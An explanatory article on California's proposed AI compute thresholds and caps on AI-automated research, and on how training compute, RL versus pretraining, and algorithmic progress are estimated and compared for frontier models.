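A separate state report, the Government Operations Agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, covers more than the size of individual models. It was published on 16 November 2026 (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Its recommendations include making developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid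 plan to stop rogue AI* describes quarterly reports on how each company divides its computing power, and state authority to cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the cap as a way to limit AI that designs its own successors.

These are recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December. If legislators adopt them, the state would receive figures on research compute, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. But the boundary between research and training would still be unclear. An AI agent that writes practice problems for the next model, for example, could count as either. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the law by relabeling their work.

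### Is compute a good place to draw a line?

California's criteria for the review are a fair test. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.

Developers can estimate training compute in advance because they know how many chips they have reserved and for how long, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP also spares small developers. At 35% utilisation, reaching it takes about 80 million hours on H100s, or $160 million at $2 an hour, so a university or a young company won't cross it by accident. Benchmark scores show that compute also tracks ability to some extent.

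It does less well on simplicity, as Heron shows, though legislators could fix much of that by listing the disputed items in the definition. It is also hard for the public to verify. Estimates for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining alone spanned a factor of five. A regulator with access to the developer's records is much better placed to check the total.

The more serious objection is that a model below the compute threshold can still be dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's models fell under 10^26 FLOP, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. Some researchers also think that a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. If so, two models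 with the same compute total can differ in ability.

The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about four and a half years. At the threefold yearly gain that Ord took from Epoch AI, the same drop would take just over two years. Meanwhile, bigger budgets put more models above the threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable but leave more capable ones uncovered, and lowering it would do the reverse.

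That is a good argument against using compute alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after Newsom's veto, recommended also considering risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). The EU's approach is similar, because exceeding its compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can also consider models below the threshold. California's definition has no such exceptions, so a mistake in setting the threshold, or in deciding what counts towards it, directly changes which models the law covers.

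## Can compute be compared between models trained in different ways?

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in 2025. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the later model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in ability, even when the two totals are in the same unit and cover the same items. Ability also depends heavily on how each developer divided the compute between training phases and on the model design and data it used.

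### What a FLOP buys in each phase

Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the actual next token at every position in the text. In RL, the model may generate 10,000 tokens and get a single score for all of them. RL therefore gives much less feedback per FLOP, but its score directly measures what the developer wants, such as whether a program runs. Pretraining on text teaches this only indirectly.

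The value of RL compute also depends on how good the model already is. With the method DeepSeek used for R1, a group of attempts at a task teaches the model nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 81% of groups of 16 will contain both successes and failures. If a weaker model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of its groups will. The weaker model uses the same FLOP per group but gets a useful signal about 500 times less often. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this scarcity of rewards as a reason why developers don't yet train language models by RL alone.

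Both phases also have diminishing returns. As a simplification, suppose a model's score rises by a points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, P, and by b points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, Q:

score = constant + a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ Q

One more FLOP of pretraining then adds a / (P ln 10) points, and one more FLOP of RL adds b / (Q ln 10) points, which is (b/a) × (P/Q) times as many.

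Suppose each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by the same amount in pretraining and in RL. If RL has used 1% as much compute as pretraining, the next FLOP of RL then adds 100 times as much as the next FLOP of pretraining. Ord roughly estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute improves a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which would make the gain from each tenfold increase in RL a third as large. The next RL FLOP would still add 33 times as much, but it would add only a third as much once the two phases use equal compute. RL can therefore have been an efficient use of compute for the first reasoning models and still be an inefficient way to keep improving later ones. Under Ord's estimate, the best split gives RL a quarter of the total compute, because at that point another FLOP adds the same amount in either phase.

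### Epoch AI's case against the summed total

In an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued against adding the phases together. The article's main example compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

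Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The two models' total training compute would then be almost the same. Epoch AI adds that using the same compute for extra pretraining would have achieved next to nothing. Its separate estimate that GPT-4o would have needed nine times its pretraining compute to reach 77% on GPQA Diamond suggests that 10% more would have raised its score from 48% to about 49%.

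Epoch AI also cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI had greatly overestimated the compute for that run, so the example supports its argument even more strongly.

The comparison with o1 is imperfect because o1 also thinks for much longer before it answers, so some of the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond comes from inference compute, which no training total includes. The example also dates from when RL compute was small. Epoch AI warns that a future model could stay far below a legal threshold and still have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch, but only if RL keeps its high returns at larger scales. The formula above suggests that returns per FLOP will fall as RL's share grows.

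### Turning a better method into an amount of compute

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would have needed for the same result. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg calculated it as follows:

1. They took OpenAI's models without reasoning training and fitted an S-curve to their benchmark scores against pretraining compute.
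2. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. They divided that by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the equivalent increase ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The claim that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute is based on this estimate.

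The gain varies between benchmarks partly because pretraining itself helps more on some than on others. The next table uses invented scores, on the assumption that each benchmark follows a simple S-curve.

| Base model | Base model with 10 times the pretraining | Reasoning model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 77% | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 77% | about 950 |
| 50% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

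The reasoning model improves by 27 points in both of the first two rows, but the gain is nearly 100 times larger in the second only because pretraining works poorly on that benchmark. The gain is also unreliable when scores are near the top of the scale. On the first benchmark, a reasoning model at 95% would have a gain of about 270, and one at 97% about 750.

Real results vary for similar reasons. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 thinking tokens, its gain was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models were barely better than others at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks where reasoning training works best. An average over benchmarks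 therefore probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

Part of the gain also comes from the model thinking for longer. Turning on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to the longer thinking, measured on a log scale. A tenfold gain would therefore be about threefold from training multiplied by about threefold from longer thinking.

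### A joint scaling law for chess

Shen and colleagues studied the trade-off between pretraining and RL in chess, where they could train many models from scratch. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and the team fitted its law to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

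Two patterns stood out. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL, and models that had seen more text in pretraining improved faster during RL. The team combined them in one formula:

success rate = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. The first term, f, is the success rate after 10^20 FLOP of RL. The second, g, is the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. In the team's fit, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises f from 14% to 24%. Pretraining therefore raises the starting level and also makes later RL more productive, an interaction that is lost when pretraining and RL compute are added into a single total.

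The team used the formula to search for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, though somewhat different splits would do almost as well. These are shares of FLOP. At the utilisation rates used earlier for DeepSeek-style training (35% for pretraining and 14% for RL), a 28% share of the FLOP would take 49% of the GPU-hours.

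The best split also depends on the test. The figures above are for pass@1, where the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, RL barely helped and occasionally hurt performance slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out good moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened bad ones.

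Even equal amounts of RL compute can produce different results. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the results of scaling RL depend on total compute and on how the base model and the set of tasks interact. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds RL compute roughly constant and varies how a developer allocates it, for example to a larger model, to more or longer rollouts, or to better scoring.

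### What happens when the law is extended to the largest models?

The team's search covered budgets up to 10^21 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining probably used hundreds of thousands of times as much compute, and the chess results don't show how to extend the curve that far.

Projections of RL's best share of compute depend on how the trend is extended. The share rose by 8 points, from 20% to 28%, as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. That growth takes about 60 times as much compute, because the best model size in the team's pretraining fit grows with compute to the power 0.63. If the share was 28% at 10^21 FLOP and kept rising by 8 points for every 60-fold increase in compute, it would reach 50% at 10^26. If it instead kept growing by the same factor of 1.4, it would reach 71% at 10^26 and pass 100% before 10^28, which is impossible.

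The formula also loses accuracy much closer to the data it was fitted to. The team tested it by leaving out all models of one size at a time and predicting their results from the other sizes. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, which had only 3.4 times as many parameters as the next largest. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models' results were already levelling off, which the formula doesn't allow for.

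Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the best split. The team's models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and every puzzle had exactly one correct solution. Training on ten times as many tokens removed 79% of the data-dependent part of the loss, compared with 48% under the language estimate the team cites. RL would therefore probably become the better use of compute at a different point for a language model of the same size.

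Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This is encouraging for the general idea, but they used only one model size, so they couldn't test how the best split changes with scale. They don't offer the chess numbers as predictions for language models.

### Sparsity and overtraining

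Pretraining totals are hard to compare, too. For a mixture-of-experts model, the 6-FLOP rule counts only the active parameters, but the inactive ones also store what the model has learned. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that this design roughly doubles the efficiency of training compute. By that estimate, the sparse K2 model's 6 × 10^23 FLOP would equal about 1.2 × 10^24 in a dense model, still well below the 4.2 × 10^24 of its dense counterpart.

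A single conversion factor is unlikely to fit every sparse model. Instella-MoE activates about a sixth of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about 3%. The extra parameters mainly increase memory use and communication, which a FLOP total doesn't include.

Developers also divide compute differently between parameters and tokens. Training a model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount is known as overtraining. The Chinchilla formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, gives a rough idea of its effect:

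loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. All three runs in the table use 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Compute a compute-optimal run would need for that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.93 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 8 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.95 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 billion | 50 trillion | 2.03 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |

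The smallest model takes ten times as much compute to train as is needed to reach its loss. But running it takes a twentieth as much compute per token as running the largest, and if many people use it, this can save far more compute than the training took. The predicted losses are rough, because all three runs use more text than the Chinchilla team used to fit the formula.

Overtraining, which means using more training tokens than the widely used Chinchilla rule of 20 per parameter, is now common. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, and the K2 team used about 680 for its dense 32-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which overtraining becomes the best use of compute once the total includes repeated attempts at test time. Their own results suggest another possible benefit, since the rate of improvement during RL depended more on the number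 of pretraining tokens than on model size.

### Data quality and distillation

A model can also learn more per FLOP from better text. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large 2024 comparison of datasets in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. The team that ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own, more carefully filtered dataset.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares improvements in data with improvements in models since GPT-2. Open datasets grew from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to much larger collections filtered by programs that predict which text will help a model learn. Its results seem to suggest that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data, though the article calls this interpretation naive. If data matters even half that much, compute comparisons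 need to account for it, but outsiders can't make that adjustment because companies disclose little about their training data.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can produce a model of nearly the same ability with far less training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only its own training, DistilBERT was over 30 times as efficient as BERT, but it also depended on BERT's training, which brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute for a slightly worse model.

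Neither figure measures better training methods in the usual sense, because the student learned from a model that already had the ability. Ho points out that a company whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its best model with less compute, but not to get a better model from another 10^25 FLOP. The exception would be a company that distills a competitor's stronger model, and it probably doesn't know how much compute that model used.

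### Effective compute and the speed of algorithmic progress

To compare models from different years, researchers sometimes adjust for better methods by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, a run that uses them and takes 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the older methods. The yearly gain in efficiency is usually called algorithmic progress, although it normally includes the effect of better data.

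Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this increase with a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that the score depends on training compute F and on the quality of the methods, b:

score = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much compute helps when the methods stay the same. The team estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each released in several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

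The result depends heavily on k, which measures how much compute helps. If compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. The result is a factor of 4 a year using only Llama 2, and a factor of 20 using only Llama 3.1. The dataset excludes distilled models.

Other estimates differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks for the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, then averages the trends using subjective weights. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments with small models.

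| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Small experiments and published estimates, for 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, as listed by Epoch AI | 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | Statistical model, pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Capability index |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI in February 2026 | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | Judgement, including post-training |
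| MIRI | 60-fold | Trends at separate levels of ability |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three well-known figures that are closer together. They imply that the compute needed halves every 6 to 8 months, or falls by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on falling prices.

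The uncertainty grows quickly with the time between the models. Over two years, Ho's yearly interval of 2 to 50 compounds to an adjustment factor of 4 to 2,500, a much wider range than the fivefold one for Astra's training compute.

Ho says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast post-training methods are improving. Trends based on a few uncertain totals can be absurd. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain repeated every month, it would compound to about 244 million-fold (5^12) over a year.

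The rate may also change over time. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. An adjustment based on older models would not account for such a change.

### Does the adjustment depend on the scale and the benchmark?

The difference in efficiency between two model designs can depend heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design. A claim that Transformers are "ten times as efficient" is therefore true only at one scale.

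This can make it look like there is progress when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between the designs widens with scale, while its gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

These figures rest on a long and fragile extrapolation, since the team's Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. The estimated total gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction moves that estimate to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that gains depend on scale is more certain than any specific multiple for models of current size. Some improvements seem to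 carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a way of keeping the values inside a network stable, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's overall capability index. On the software engineering version, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Converting these scores into effective compute would give Astra more than Fable 5.1 on the first index and less on the second, although neither model's actual training compute had changed.

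These objections rule out a single conversion rate between old and new compute, but not the idea of effective compute. A developer that trains models with both the old and new methods at several sizes can reliably measure the gain on one test over that range. Outsiders can often be confident that there was a gain, even when its size is uncertain. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32 and about 3,000 times, which is large even at the low end.

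### Which comparisons are sound?

A comparison of compute is sound when the models share a base model and a training recipe and only one quantity changes. The chess experiments meet this standard, and so do runs where researchers save a model at several points and test each version the same way. Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5 come close. Cursor reported using 20 times as much RL for 1.5 on the same pretrained model, though it may also have improved the tasks or the method. The comparison of o1 with o3 is less secure because Kourabi and Patel report a shared base model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

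Compute comparisons between different designs or companies are weak, but they can still be useful if the gap is large. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.5 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. Adjusting for algorithmic progress with Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year reduces the gap in effective compute to between 2 and 9 times. Llama stays ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that Meta and DeepSeek both used methods typical for their release dates, which may be wrong.

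Some compute comparisons are uninformative. If one model's compute went almost entirely to pretraining and another's went mostly to RL, equal totals of 10^25 FLOP are no reason to expect similar ability. A distilled model's low total is not evidence that its developer could have trained an equally good model without the teacher. If two companies each claim ten times the effective compute of their previous model without naming the older method, the scale and the test, readers can't tell which company improved more.

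## Is the training compute of leading models still rising?

The best-known outside estimate of the growth rate is Epoch AI's, and it has changed little. In a 2025 projection, Epoch AI assumed that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, lists fivefold growth a year for leading language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Small differences in the rate matter over time. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, while fivefold growth multiplies it by over 3,000.

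The rate is an average since 2020. We can only tell whether compute is still growing that fast from the newest data points, which are the least certain.

### How a model gets a place on the line

In a mid-2025 table, Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. When a developer doesn't state a total, Epoch AI estimates it from what the developer did disclose.

| Basis of the estimate | Example | Estimate | Epoch AI's label |
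|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated by the developer | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | High-precision |
| Parameters and tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | High-precision |
| Chips and time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision |
| Cost | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision |
| Multiple of another model | Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision |
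| Comparison with similar models | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative |

Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At each chip's BF16 peak of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, they could have done about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute therefore implies that the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed.

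The benchmark method estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of known models one at a time, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

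### Why benchmark estimates can't link compute to ability

Suppose older models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP score 60% on a benchmark, and those trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP score 75%. A company then trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but better data, and it scores 75%. The benchmark method would estimate its training compute at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the actual amount.

On a chart of compute over time, the company now appears to have used four times as much compute as it did. On a chart of score against compute, the new model sits exactly on the old curve because its compute was estimated from that curve, so it looks like further evidence that more compute produces better scores. Plotted at its true compute, the model would sit well above the curve and show that better data can also raise scores.

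The method therefore tends to overestimate compute growth when training methods improve. If compute grew 1.7-fold a year while training methods became three times as efficient each year, estimates based on a fixed set of older models would show compute growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI reduces the problem by leaving out older, less efficient models when it fits the curves. It also chose not to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model was so recent that the estimate would have been too high. It excluded reasoning models such as o1 because their scores depend partly on how long they think.

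A model's ability also affects some of the other estimates. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because the model did better than Inflection-2. That is a reasonable guess about one model, but anyone studying how ability depends on compute should leave it out, along with the estimates based on benchmarks.

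### What happens to the trend as companies disclose less

Only nine of the 33 models have a high-precision label, and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the 33, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI judged only that their training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP.

Errors of this size make a growth rate hard to measure over a short period. If two models came out two years apart, and each estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 in a random direction, the ratio between them is typically off by a factor of about 3. If measured growth is fivefold a year, true growth could then easily be anywhere from 2.9-fold to 8.7-fold. Averaging over many models reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if better training methods push most of the estimates upwards.

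The firm figures are also an unrepresentative sample. Meta published its models' parameters, so anyone could count them. xAI talked about its chips because the size of its cluster was a selling point. Amodei gave a cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to deny that it had cost billions, and DeepSeek published low figures that advertised its engineering. Companies have more reason to publish when a run is impressively large or surprisingly small than when it is ordinary. Grok 4 may be the largest run on Epoch AI's public record partly because xAI disclosed more than its rivals.

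Missing models can also hide a slowdown, because the trend line is fitted without them. If the leading companies stopped scaling up and also stopped disclosing, a line fitted to the remaining points would keep much of its old slope. Epoch AI's dataset also leaves out unannounced models and adds others only after release, often months after training.

### GPT-5 and the missing hundredfold step

Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's total, it would have reached about 10^27 FLOP by the time GPT-5 came out, 29 months after GPT-4. Transformer gives the same figure for a GPT-5 that continued the roughly hundredfold increases between earlier GPT generations.

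The evidence that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 is mostly circumstantial. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5 shared GPT-4o's base model, and Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. However, both figures seem to come from benchmark scores, and a ratio of 1.7 is within that method's usual error. The gap may well be larger than the table suggests, since Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, and Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, which this comparison leaves out, could have narrowed the gap in total compute.

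Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gave Transformer practical reasons for the smaller run. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Post-training offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something better that summer and could not wait another year for a larger cluster.

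Some commentators concluded instead that extra pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and You believes OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If the obstacle was instead a shortage of chips, OpenAI would pretrain a much larger model once it had them. Epoch AI's researchers expected this, and thought GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

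### Did growth resume with GPT-6?

OpenAI did pretrain a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. The earlier calculation put its training compute at 3.9 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the low end is six times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI attributes its pretraining progress during 2026 mainly to research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. This is good evidence that the pause was temporary.

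The rate of growth is much less clear. The next table compares Astra, with a central estimate of 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, to the two large models of February 2025, about 18 months earlier.

| Starting point | Yearly growth, low estimate for Astra | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3-fold | 4.8-fold | 10-fold |
| Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |

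The first row fits Epoch AI's trend almost perfectly, but it depends on a figure for GPT-4.5 that was probably estimated from benchmark results. If GPT-4.5's training run was about as large as Grok 3's, the second row also describes OpenAI, and OpenAI's largest run has grown slowly.

The second row is also the better guide to the largest run by any company. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the record rose about 22-fold in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release, and no plausible inputs give an estimate that high for Astra's pretraining. Reinforcement learning would add to Astra's total, and Google, Meta or xAI may have done a larger run without disclosing it. On the public evidence, though, the largest runs have probably grown more slowly than fivefold a year since early 2025.

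Growth in training compute may slow once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading models should reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If all the other sources of growth continued, compute growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

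The supply of chips is also growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold a year needs twice as large a share of that supply every year. The share can still grow, because the five developers with the most compute probably have access to less than half of the world's total, according to another estimate from Epoch AI, but it can't keep doubling every year for long.

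### What Anthropic said on 4 December 2026

The second test of the trend came from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founders who were first and second authors on the 2020 scaling-law paper and helped make training compute a closely watched figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) mainly discussed a different measure, pretraining loss. But he also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. McCandlish said the same on X and added that these included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

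It is a narrower statement than it first appears:

- "Most" means more than half. If Anthropic released twelve models, five could have gone over the limit. The smaller Haiku and Sonnet models would help to make up the majority, although McCandlish's addition means that they can't be the whole of it.
- "Released" leaves out three internal models that Kaplan plotted in the same essay, from August, September and November. One of them is the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally.
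- The figure is only an upper limit.
- Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish named the models, so Epoch AI can't use the statement to place any particular one on its line.
- It is only partly clear what the total covers. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed that reinforcement learning counts. The treatment of synthetic data and of teacher models remains open.

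Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of model sizes, suggested in the same thread that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training could have used less than 10^26 FLOP while still depending on a training run that used well over that amount.

An upper limit also doesn't establish that Anthropic's training runs have stopped growing. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, within a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. A 2026 model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have used 2.6 times that estimate, while one trained with 3 × 10^25 would have used slightly less than it.

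### Which estimates it contradicts

The clearest casualty is Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, some of which Anthropic released in 2026. Nesov had started from Anthropic's prices and a guess at its profit margin, which suggested how much computation each token needed and so how many active parameters the models had. He then assumed 120 training tokens for each active parameter:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

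In reply to backslashN, he concluded that some Opus models were probably below 10^26 and cut the estimate to 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the first figure. Nesov now assumes 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, running in BF16 instead of FP8, which halves the speed of each chip. The new numbers fit both the price and the statement, but other combinations would too.

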